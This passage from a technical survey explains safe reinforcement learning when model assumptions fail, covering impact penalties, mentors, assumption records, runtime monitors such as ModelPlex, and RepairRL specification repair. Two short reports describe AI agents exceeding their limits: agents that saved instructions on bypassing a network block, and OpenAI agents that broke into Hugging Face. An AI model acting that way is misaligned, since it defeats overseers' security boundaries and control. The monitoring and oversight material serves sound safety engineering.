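*Impact penalties* discourage the agent from changing what it could do later, so nobody has to label each object. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, test a method called attainable utility preservation. (Turner also wrote the whitelisting post, under his pen name TurnTrout.) The method replaces the task reward R with

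R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

There are n reference goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ weights the penalty. If one of the goals needs an intact vase, breaking the vase lowers Qᵢ, and the agent is penalized for the difference.

They tested it in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and its side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells, which didn't affect its reward. The single reference goal came from a small network trained on the agent's random exploration, so nobody chose it with the green cells in mind. Across four tasks, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects that an ordinary agent did. It earned more task reward than the ordinary agent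 on two tasks, about the same on one and less on another.

The weight λ was important. These are the results for one of the tasks:

| Final weight λ | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

At the highest weight, the agent stopped moving. Adding reference goals didn't reliably help either. With four goals instead of one, the side-effect score rose to 3.77 and the reward fell to 9.6, which surprised Turner and colleagues.

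The method still depends on labels, but for choosing the weight rather than for training the agent. The agent never learned that green cells matter, but the experimenters had to know this to calculate the side-effect score, which they needed to tell that 0.1 was a better weight than 0.01 or 1. The method also assumes that doing nothing is possible and harmless, which is reasonable for a robot standing in a hall but not for a car on a motorway. It offers no protection during training, when the agent can still make damaging mistakes.

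Krakovna and colleagues give the agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out an unknown future task, whose goal is equally likely to be any possible state. In a model where a vase is either intact or broken, half the states contain an intact vase, so an agent that breaks it makes half the future tasks impossible. The same is true of any two-valued feature that can't be restored, including whether a worthless jam jar is intact. Treating all goals as equally likely is therefore an assumption about what people value.

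Their agent also needs a baseline. Without one, the agent has a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, because eating the food makes every future task involving it impossible. With a baseline, the agent gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible by default. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere. But they assume someone supplies the baseline and leave the choice of one to future work.

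The baseline's starting point also matters. In their example of the open door, the wind and the vase, if the comparison restarts at every step, the broken vase becomes the default as soon as the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close it. If the comparison runs from the beginning of the task, the vase is intact by default, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

### Relying on a mentor

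An agent can also learn from a *mentor*, a person or program that already behaves safely. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them until their combined probability exceeds β, and chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. It lets the mentor act when the mentor might do much better or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

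Let E be something that has never happened, such as a glass breaking. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the agent's initial belief in one particular gloomy model. This model matches reality until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the agent keeps it under consideration, any plan that would cause E now has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

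This approach is attractive because nobody has to describe E. But if w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and that E is simple enough for those models to recognise. The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's actions, so people have to trust the mentor not to break the glass. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealisation, because the calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

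Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without further assumptions, an agent either asks a mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. They get around this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that an action that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar states.

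*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the method to agents that must also earn reward. Before taking an action, the agent looks for the most similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help again. Over time, the share of steps on which it asks and its average shortfall from the mentor's reward both approach zero.

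They approach zero slowly, however. If n numbers describe a state, the limit on questions over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Here is what that means for a million steps, leaving out the constants:

| Numbers describing a state | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 102, as for the simulated humanoid in the CPO experiments | 935,000 | 94% |

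Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and can measure the similarity of two states perfectly. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray are normally about equally dangerous, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the similarity measure would have to treat them as very different. Someone who builds such a measure therefore needs to know where the dangerous boundaries are, which is much of the information in a partition.

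The mentor doesn't have to be perfect. But the guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor, so an agent that copies the mentor's mistakes can still meet it.

### An assumption record for the household robot

Whichever method the modeller chooses, some assumptions remain, and each needs an entry that another person can check. The record below uses invented details for the switch-room robot. Both entries support the claim that the robot can reach the switch without dirtying the carpet or breaking anything in the first box.

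| | The first box | The robot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Nothing in the box breaks if the robot pushes it half a metre or less | At most 1% of position readings are wrong by more than 5 cm |
| Scope | This robot with its present motor, on the flat part of this floor | This room, with the lights on and the furniture in its present place |
| Who set it | The owner chose the label on 1 March; the installer entered it | The installer, on 1 March |
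| Evidence | The owner emptied the box and found only towels | The installer checked 300 readings with a tape measure, and none was wrong by more than 5 cm |
| Sign of failure | A push takes over 20% more force than on 1 March, or the box moves more than half a metre | The wheel counters and the laser scanner disagree by more than 5 cm |
| Response | Lock the box, take the long way round and ask the owner | Stop and call the owner |
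| Expiry | Someone repacks or moves the box, the robot gets new parts or software, or 1 June arrives | Someone moves the furniture, the robot gets new parts or software, or 1 June arrives |

Writing the entries down exposes some weaknesses. Three hundred correct readings support the 1% figure with 95% confidence, but they don't show that a reading is never wrong. If the robot takes one reading on each of the 14 steps of the long route, the chance of at least one bad reading could be as high as 14%. The owner could accept that risk, ask for more test readings, or have the robot stay further from the carpet.

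The owner's look inside the box is much better evidence than trial pushes would be, because ten pushes without a breakage would still be compatible with a 26% chance of breakage per push at the same confidence level. The sign of failure is weaker, because the robot won't detect the change if the owner replaces the towels with glassware of the same weight, so the owner must remember to cancel the entry.

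Who set a label matters because the owner may have been wrong about the contents, or the installer may have entered the wrong box. A "free" label should have a full entry, but a short note is enough for a "locked" one, because a mistake there usually only wastes time. Engineers can also write some assumptions in a formal language, such as the logic GR(1), so that a program can read them.

### A shared list for automated vehicles

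The owner and installer had to think of every assumption themselves, but developers of automated vehicles can start from a published list. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), contains a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might do. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), developers have to consider these assumptions when they build safety models for automated driving. The standard also includes methods for checking whether a model accounts for them.

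The assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour and set bounds on it. An example in the overview is whether a vehicle should allow for other road users jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what experience suggests. The designer of a shield has to make the same choice when deciding what the abstraction allows.

A later guide, IEEE 3321 (2024), covers how to choose values for these assumptions in a particular situation, update them as the situation develops, and validate the choice by analysing the safety model's output. The labels can therefore depend on context, as with the toddler behind the box.

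A shared list helps most with finding omissions. A reviewer who reads only the developer's record may not notice that cyclists are missing, but can find the gap by comparing the record with the standard. The standard is about other road users, so the developer still has to record assumptions about the vehicle's own sensors separately. A similar list for household robots might start with people and pets walking in, someone moving the furniture, and the wind opening a door, but no general list could include the contents of one family's boxes.

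### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

IEEE sees formal safety models as a source of transparency because people can verify them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues for a similar approach to AI in general. The approach uses a *world model* that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier* that produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The specification contains the partition.

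An explicit world model is useful because people can criticise it. If the model of the switch room leaves out the heating, a reviewer can spot the omission by reading the list of features. A neural network that has learned what its actions do may have the same gap, but a reviewer can't find it this way because the network has no such list.

Critics doubt that anyone could build such a model for the systems that worry people most. Physics, chemistry and biology don't come with a complete set of symbolic rules that a verifier could use. Even if they did, nobody could measure the state of the real world accurately enough to prove much about what happens next. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes this objection about biology, arguing that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology and would also involve quantum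 chemistry. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because people who built only such tools couldn't compete with those building generally capable AI.

Supporters reply that past experience is a poor guide. They accept that few engineers use formal methods today, but they expect AI to make proofs and verified software much easier to produce, and they think stronger adversaries will make both more necessary. This reply addresses the complaint that verification takes too much work, but not the complaint about the world model, because making a proof easier to produce provides no new evidence about what is in the box.

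A model can be useful without being complete. The water-tank shield, for example, needed only limits on the flow, not a model of the fluid dynamics. A modeller may be able to set safe limits on a process without understanding it in detail, although a second tap was enough to break the tank's limits.

This reply is more convincing when the agent can affect less. A guarantee for a robot with a weak motor in a single room needs perhaps a few dozen assumptions, and the robot's owner can check most of them in an afternoon. For an agent that can email anyone or design new molecules, it is hard to see how anyone would know that the list of assumptions was complete. An explicit model of such an agent's surroundings could still help reviewers find mistakes, but a proof based on it would be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

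## Monitoring the assumptions while the agent runs

The record for the household robot lists a sign of failure for each assumption, but something has to watch for these signs while the robot runs. A program that does this is a *monitor*. Many monitors only report when the agent reaches an unsafe state, which doesn't help if the labels are wrong. A monitor can also check whether events still fit the model, which can warn people that a label may no longer apply.

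### Monitoring the state and monitoring the model

A monitor for unsafe states uses the same labels as the planner, so it can't detect an unsafe state that the labels miss, as in the example with 50 routes.

A monitor of model fit compares what happens with what the model allows. In the shielded water tank, for example, the second tap can lower the level from 4 litres to 2 in one second, although the model allows a fall of at most 1 litre. The monitor raises an alarm at this fall, which a monitor for unsafe states would miss because a tank holding 2 litres is neither dry nor overflowing. The shield's permission to close the valve at 4 litres depends on the same outflow limit, so the alarm also shows that this permission is no longer justified.

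### ModelPlex: deriving the checks from a proof

It's easy to make mistakes when writing such checks by hand. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives them automatically from a model already proved safe. The model is a *hybrid program*, which describes a controller's decisions and uses differential equations to describe the physics that follows.

Their running example is another water tank. The level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller measures the level at least once every ε seconds and chooses a net flow f. It may drain at most 1 litre per second, and it may not add water so fast that the tank could overflow before its next turn:

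−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If the tank can hold 100 litres and the controller runs every second, then at 99.5 litres the controller may add at most 0.5 litres per second. A tank that follows this model provably never overflows.

Monitoring the level itself gives a warning too late, because once the level is above m, the tank has already overflowed. Monitoring the *invariant*, a condition that the proof shows the model always preserves, would give a warning just as late in this example, because the invariant is also 0 ≤ x ≤ m.

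ModelPlex instead asks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. This is hard to answer quickly, because the program contains loops, free choices and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore simplifies the question in advance into arithmetic that a computer can check while the system runs. For the tank, with an earlier level x₀ and a level x₁ measured t seconds later, all of these must hold:

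- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε, so the controller chose a permitted flow.
- x₁ = x₀ + f · t, so the level changed as the flow predicts.
- x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, so the levels are possible and the controller ran on time.

The *model monitor* checks whether measurements match the model's predictions. Suppose a tank holds 60 litres, the inflow is 0.5 litres per second and the next measurement comes after one second. The level should then be 60.5 litres. If the sensor reads 59.8, the monitor raises an alarm, even though the tank is far from overflowing.

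The real amount of water never matches the equation exactly, so the monitor has to allow for a small difference. If it allows 0.2 litres per check, it would miss a leak of 0.1 litres per second, which loses 6 litres a minute.

Two other monitors check for problems in advance. The *controller monitor* checks each decision before it takes effect and replaces a forbidden one with an action that the proof covers. The *prediction monitor* checks whether a limited departure from the model could make the system unsafe before the next check. If the true flow may differ from the chosen one by up to 0.2 litres per second, choosing a flow of 0.5 when the level is 99.5 litres could raise it to 100.2 by the next check. At that level, the prediction monitor would therefore start a fallback action if the controller chose a flow above 0.3.

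If the model monitor's formula is true for the current measurements, the proof applies to what the system has just done. If the formula is false, the system is still safe at that moment, provided the prediction monitor approved the previous decision. This requires checks at most ε seconds apart and a valid limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Without such a limit, the monitors still detect departures whenever they take measurements, but the fallback is only a best effort.

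Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a simulated tank that has an unsafe controller and departs slightly from the model. Without the monitors, the tank would break its limits. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach by producing verified controller programs with such monitors and evaluating them on ordinary robot hardware. Safety here depends on whether the model of the physical environment is accurate, which the monitors check during operation.

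An older arrangement called *Simplex* also switches from an unverified controller to a trusted one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex differs by proving its monitors correct and by checking compliance with the whole model, whereas Simplex monitors check only whether the controls are safe. ModelPlex can therefore detect a leak even if the controller made every decision correctly.

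### Learning while the monitors run

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use these checks to restrict a learning agent. Their method, *justified speculative control*, takes a proved model, its two ModelPlex monitors and any reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step it does the following:

1. Use the model monitor to test whether the model can explain the last transition.
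2. If it can, let the agent choose only among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If it can't, let the agent choose any action.

The agent provably stays safe as long as every transition passes the model monitor. This guarantee applies both during training and to the finished policy, but it assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

The third step removes all restrictions when the model fails, much like the paradise state in the published shield, because a wrong model may permit dangerous actions and forbid the only safe ones. But the agent then has no guarantee, so Fulton and Platzer also turn the monitor's yes-or-no result into a number and use it as a reward. This teaches the agent to return to situations that the model describes.

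They tested this on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car in front. Where the model was accurate, the restricted agent found safe policies faster than the original learning algorithm. Where it was inaccurate, the extra reward reduced the number of unsafe states. They call these results preliminary.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several models, each with its own safety proof. An engineer can produce them by changing one model in ways that also update its proof, for example by adding noise to the motors or by letting a fixed obstacle move. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every model still in the set. After each step, the program discards the models that are inconsistent with what happened.

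By the theorem, the agent never reaches an unsafe state if one model in the starting set is accurate and some action is always safe under all the models the program has not discarded. The observations never contradict the accurate model, so the program never discards it, and every action the agent takes is safe under it.

For example, suppose a car approaches a parked lorry at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8, 6.4 or 4.8 metres per second squared, depending on which of three models is correct. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which gives about 25, 31 and 42 metres. If the car doesn't know which model is correct, it has to start braking 42 metres from the lorry. If it tests its brakes early and finds a rate of 6.4, it can discard the other models and wait until it is 31 metres away.

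Fulton and Platzer therefore give a version of the algorithm that prefers actions whose results will eliminate models. If every wrong model can always be ruled out by some safe action, the set of models eventually shrinks to the accurate one with probability 1.

In the cruise-control test, an unknown factor multiplied the car's relative acceleration. This factor was constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and avoided 204 crashes that occurred with justified speculative control. It also earned more reward. This is a large improvement, but the starting set included the true model, as the theorem requires.

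If the road in the example is icy and the brakes can slow the car by only 3.2 metres per second every second, the car needs 63 metres to stop. It starts braking 42 metres from the lorry and hits it at about 11 metres per second. Measurements along the way contradict all three models, so the program discards all three models. The published algorithm permits an action if it is safe under every remaining model. When no models remain, every action meets this condition, so the designer has to add a separate fallback.

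### Combining monitors that are unsure

ModelPlex gives a yes-or-no answer, but a monitor often has only indirect evidence about an assumption. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) have each monitor report a *confidence*, an estimate of the probability that its assumption holds. They then combine these confidences into one for the whole guarantee.

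Engineers start with a system verified under explicit assumptions, and with a logical formula that defines which combinations of those assumptions are enough for safety. They build a monitor for each assumption and use recorded data to *calibrate* it so that, for example, the assumption holds about 80% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.8. They then choose a way to combine the monitors' outputs.

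If safety requires two assumptions to both hold, the simplest way to combine the confidence in each is to multiply. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. If the second falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.09, whereas the average would fall only to 0.5. Averaging is a poor choice because one failed assumption is enough to invalidate the proof.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove two kinds of bound on the combined confidence. One limits its average error as an estimate of safety, and is the sum of three numbers: the combined monitor's error about the assumptions, the chance that real behaviour outside the model is still safe, and the chance that modelled behaviour outside the assumptions is still safe. The last two matter because a broken assumption doesn't always lead to harm, so a monitor of assumptions may predict failures that never happen.

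The other bound limits how far the monitor can overstate safety, which is the more dangerous error. If the combined confidence never exceeds the probability that the assumptions hold by more than some amount, it never exceeds the probability of safety by more than that amount.

The bound on overstatement is loose when two confidences are multiplied. If each monitor's error is at most 0.1, the bound allows the product to be too high by 0.35, and even with two perfectly calibrated monitors it allows 0.25. The proofs also assume that the two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues call this a cautious simplification unless the assumptions fail for a shared reason. For example, a power cut in a house might turn off both the lights that the robot's camera needs and the network that carries its position readings.

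They tested the method on two simulated machines with neural network controllers:

- **A car in a valley.** Its engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to back up the opposite slope first. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The proof assumes a suitable starting position and sensor noise, and a hill that isn't too steep. In the tests, the hill was randomly either the assumed one or a steeper one.
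- **An underwater vehicle following a pipeline.** It has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The proof assumes a suitable position and heading, and normal steering. In the tests, a fin had a 33% chance of getting stuck.

One monitor simulated many possible states of the machine, weighted each by how well it fitted the observations, and calculated the weighted share that met the assumption about the machine's state. The other tested whether the last few observations fitted the equations of motion.

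The table shows how well each confidence measure separated safe cases from unsafe ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe case, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Source of the confidence | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the state only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Monitor of the motion only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
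| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every combination did better than either monitor alone. The last two methods have an advantage because they learn from recordings of both monitors together, while the product lets engineers develop and calibrate each monitor separately. The Bayesian estimate separated the cases well, but its confidence values for the car's safety were off by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.13 for the product.

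When the assumptions failed in these tests, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time, so a failed assumption was a strong sign that the vehicle was unsafe.

Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence during calibration. The product then no longer overstated safety for the vehicle, but for the car its largest overstatement fell only from 0.18 to 0.176. One of the car's monitors had become more cautious on average but less so when its confidence was at least 90%. The researchers suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

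### Monitoring the conditions in which a component was validated

A monitor can also check whether a sensor is working in the conditions its maker's guarantee covers. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser sensor's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned program, has no guarantee.

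The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser readings are both within half a metre of the true distance, the median must be too, whatever the camera reading is. In rain, the laser's accuracy is no longer guaranteed, so bad readings from the laser and camera together could make the median wrong.

Vin and colleagues use these conditions to decide what to test. They prove that the readings are accurate in dry weather behind a wide car, and simulate only the remaining cases. A monitor in the car could use the same conditions to check whether the proof applies. It would have to detect rain and measure the width of the car in front. If it measured the width with the unguaranteed camera, the check would depend on a component that the system was designed not to rely on.

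*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each learned component state the conditions in which it is expected to be reliable, and report "unknown" or a degraded status when those conditions fail. This would at least warn the braking system that a reading was doubtful. Because the paper is a research agenda, it doesn't show how well such systems work.

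### False alarms

A monitor with a low error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a violation occurs once in 10,000 steps. The monitor detects 99% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other steps. In a million steps, we would expect this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps with a violation | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 steps without one | 9,999 | 989,901 |

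Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are correct. If the monitor checks once a second, it raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A robot that stopped each time would get little done, and its owner would probably turn the monitor off. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

One remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of two in a row is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. A violation that lasts long enough would still set off both alarms about 98% of the time, so about half of the confirmed alarms would be correct. But false alarms often have a lasting cause, such as sunlight on a camera, in which case the second alarm adds little information.

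### Alarms that come too late

Waiting for a second alarm also takes time, and the fallback can be too late even if it starts at the first alarm. Suppose the monitor checks every second, the fallback takes two seconds to work, and harm follows 2.5 seconds after the violation begins. The fallback is then too late whenever the monitor takes more than half a second to detect the violation. If violations begin at random times between checks, this happens half the time, even if the monitor never misses one.

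The table shows the latest time at which the fallback could finish with other settings:

| Time between checks | Alarms needed | Fallback finishes by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 3 seconds |
| 1 second | 2 | 4 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 1 | 2.5 seconds |
| 0.25 seconds | 2 | 2.5 seconds |
| 0.2 seconds | 2 | 2.4 seconds |

Only the settings in the last row always trigger the fallback in time, and they leave a tenth of a second to read the sensors and do the calculations. At one check per second, waiting for two alarms always makes the fallback late. Faster checks solve this, but readings a fifth of a second apart are more likely to share an error, which makes the second alarm a weaker safeguard.

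The shielded water tank has a similar problem. If the agent closes the valve at 4 litres and the level then falls by 2 litres a second, the model monitor raises its alarm when 2 litres are left. The three-second rule requires the valve to stay closed for another two seconds, but the tank runs dry after one. Breaking the rule and opening the valve immediately would delay this by only one second in the worst case.

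According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), ModelPlex detects violations in the physical effects at the earliest possible time. But a monitor that waits for a measurement may start the fallback too late, even when the system could have recovered if the fallback had started as soon as the violation began. A prediction monitor avoids this delay by acting before a violation occurs. In the example with one-second checks, it would start the fallback whenever a permitted departure from the model could cause harm within three seconds. The agent would have to keep a larger safety margin even when nothing was wrong.

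### What a monitor can't detect

A monitor can only use what the system measures. ModelPlex checks whether the measured values of the model's variables fit the model, so if the model has no vase, a broken vase doesn't count as a departure from it. The monitor would detect the accident only if it changed something else that the monitor checks, such as the force needed to move the robot.

An agent that can affect its sensors can also hide departures from the model. Sensor faults can hide them too. For example, a level sensor that always reports the predicted value would make a leaking tank look normal.

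The monitor's own assumptions may also fail. Li and colleagues give the example of monitors that use *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past data to put statistical limits on future errors. These limits depend on the data distribution staying the same between design and use. A change that makes the agent's model wrong may therefore also make the monitor unreliable.

Calibration has the same weakness. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor for the underwater vehicle on data in which a fin sticks 33% of the time, but in real use it sticks 1% of the time. If the monitor otherwise behaves the same, a reported confidence of 50% that the steering works should be about 98%. This error causes needless alarms. If the two rates are swapped, the error is more dangerous, because a reported confidence of 98% should be about 50%.

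Ruchkin and colleagues have a longer-term goal of monitoring the assumptions that other monitors rely on. This could catch some of these failures, for example by checking how often the fin sticks. But such a monitor would need its own sensors and calibration data, so people would still have to check some assumptions themselves.

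## Responding to a failed assumption and validating again

When a monitor raises an alarm, the agent is usually in the middle of a task. It can stop, hand control to a simpler program, ask a person, or continue under repaired rules. Any of these can cause harm in the wrong situation, so the modeller has to decide in advance which one to use.

### Stopping, switching and asking

Stopping is the obvious response and often the right one, but it can cause side effects of its own. A robot that stops in an empty hall does no damage. If it stops with a box halfway over the top stair, the box may fall, and if it stops just after opening an outside door, the cat may get out.

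The program controlling the shielded water tank can't stop safely, whether the valve is open or closed. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres when the program freezes. With the valve open, up to 2 litres flow in each second and perhaps nothing flows out, so the tank could overflow after 25 seconds. With the valve closed, the tank could run dry after 50 seconds, or after 25 if someone has connected the second tap. An engineer could make it safe to wait by fitting another valve on the outlet and closing both.

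Stopping a software agent doesn't undo what it has already done. In the trial by Jha and colleagues, for example, one agent saved instructions for later agents on how to bypass a network block, and stopping that agent would not have deleted the instructions.

A fallback controller can bring the system to a safer state, but it has its own assumptions. If the household robot's position readings have become unreliable, a fallback that drives it back to its charging dock may fail because it uses those readings, while lowering the arm and turning off the motors doesn't require them. The modeller should therefore list the assumptions behind each fallback and choose one that doesn't depend on the assumption that failed.

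Asking a person works only if the person can answer before harm occurs. If a tank may run dry in 25 seconds, an owner who takes five minutes to answer the phone can't prevent it. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits, and a rule for what to do if nobody answers.

OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about a model's activity. If an alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

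The agent could still keep working for an hour, which is 360 actions if it takes one every ten seconds. The stop itself is much faster. By November, OpenAI had a control system that halts a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Nearly all of the possible delay therefore comes from noticing the problem and judging whether it is real.

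### A mine pump with two conflicting rules

Sometimes the system can't wait and its old rules no longer work. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents RepairRL, a method that rewrites a shield's specification when an assumption about the environment fails.

The specification uses GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", a logic that separates what the environment must do from what the system must do:

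(startₑ ∧ alwaysₑ ∧ recurringₑ) → (startₛ ∧ alwaysₛ ∧ recurringₛ)

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, e, and the right side contains the guarantees about the system, s. Each side can include initial conditions, rules that hold at every step, and events that keep recurring. A specification is *realizable* if the system has a strategy that meets the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions.

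One of their examples is a pump that removes water from a mine. Pumping while methane is present could cause an explosion. The engineer writes four rules:

| | Rule |
|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | After two steps of pumping, the water is not high |
| Assumption 2 | High water and methane never occur together |
| Guarantee 1 | If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step |
| Guarantee 2 | If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step |

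As long as assumption 2 holds, the pump can always obey both guarantees. If the assumption fails because the water is high while methane is present, guarantee 1 requires the pump to run and guarantee 2 requires it to be off. The left side of the GR(1) formula is then false, which makes the whole formula true whatever the pump does. The formula therefore doesn't resolve the conflict, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

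### How RepairRL repairs the rules

RepairRL responds in these steps:

1. An *environment checker* compares each observation with the assumptions. When it sees high water and methane together, it raises a flag and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions so that they allow what has just happened. In the mine, it can simply delete assumption 2.
3. Another program checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it builds a new shield and the guarantees stay the same.
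4. If they aren't, this program finds a *counter-strategy*, a way for the environment to force a violation. In the mine, the environment only has to produce high water and methane together.
5. The learning program uses the counter-strategy to weaken the guarantees. It may need several rounds before a strategy exists and the other program can build the new shield.

For the mine, guarantee 1 becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step". Guarantee 2 stays the same.

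The logic doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken. The programs could have kept guarantee 1 and changed guarantee 2 to require the pump to be off only when the water is low, which would prevent flooding at the risk of an explosion. Georgescu and colleagues weaken guarantee 1 because they assume that pumping with methane present is highly dangerous. This judgement about which harm is worse is sensible for most mines, but people might choose differently if miners were trapped below the rising water. The modeller should write down the order of priority beforehand, because an automatic repair leaves no time to discuss it.

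Georgescu and colleagues prove a soundness theorem about the repair. If the original specification was realizable, the repaired one has these properties:

- Its assumptions allow the events that caused the alarm.
- It is realizable.
- Its assumptions are the same as before or weaker, so it covers at least as many environments.
- Its guarantees are the same as before or weaker, so it may promise less.

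The agent therefore always has a permitted action after the repair. But the theorem doesn't show that the new assumptions are true, or that people would accept the new guarantees. If every stricter repair fails, the procedure can end with a guarantee that is true whatever happens and so provides no protection.

The simulated mine can fill up completely even when the pump follows every repaired rule. At the highest inflow, water rises from the "high" mark to the maximum level in four steps without pumping. If methane is present, there is a 32% chance that it lasts at least another four steps.

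To close this gap, Georgescu and colleagues also try a guarantee that high water always goes down eventually. This is unrealizable by itself because methane could stay forever, so they add an assumption that methane keeps clearing for at least two steps in a row. No finite number of observations can prove this assumption false, since the methane could still clear later. The environment checker can only warn that methane has been present for a long time. An assumption with a deadline, such as "methane clears within 50 steps", would be easier to monitor.

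### Results in the mine and in Seaquest

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where high water and methane never coincided, then tested them in one where the two could coincide. The reward penalizes pumping, switching the pump and high water, so it is negative, and values closer to zero are better. A test episode counts as a success if the agent follows both repaired rules throughout.

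| Controller | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield for the original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with RepairRL | 100% | −765 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 1% | −780 |

The RepairRL agent was the only learning agent that followed the rules, and its costs were about a quarter lower than those of the fixed controller with the same rules. The agent with the fixed shield spent 99% of its time in states where the shield could work, but failed every episode because of the other 1%. Constrained Policy Optimization had met the constraints in every training episode, so nobody could have predicted from its training record what would happen when the assumption failed.

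Their other test used Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original rules assumed that a dive uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test the rate doubled once the oxygen had fallen to 48 of 64 units. Shields based on the original rate failed in nearly every episode. With RepairRL, the submarine never ran out of oxygen and earned an average reward of 59. Constrained Policy Optimization was equally safe, but so cautious that it earned only 20.

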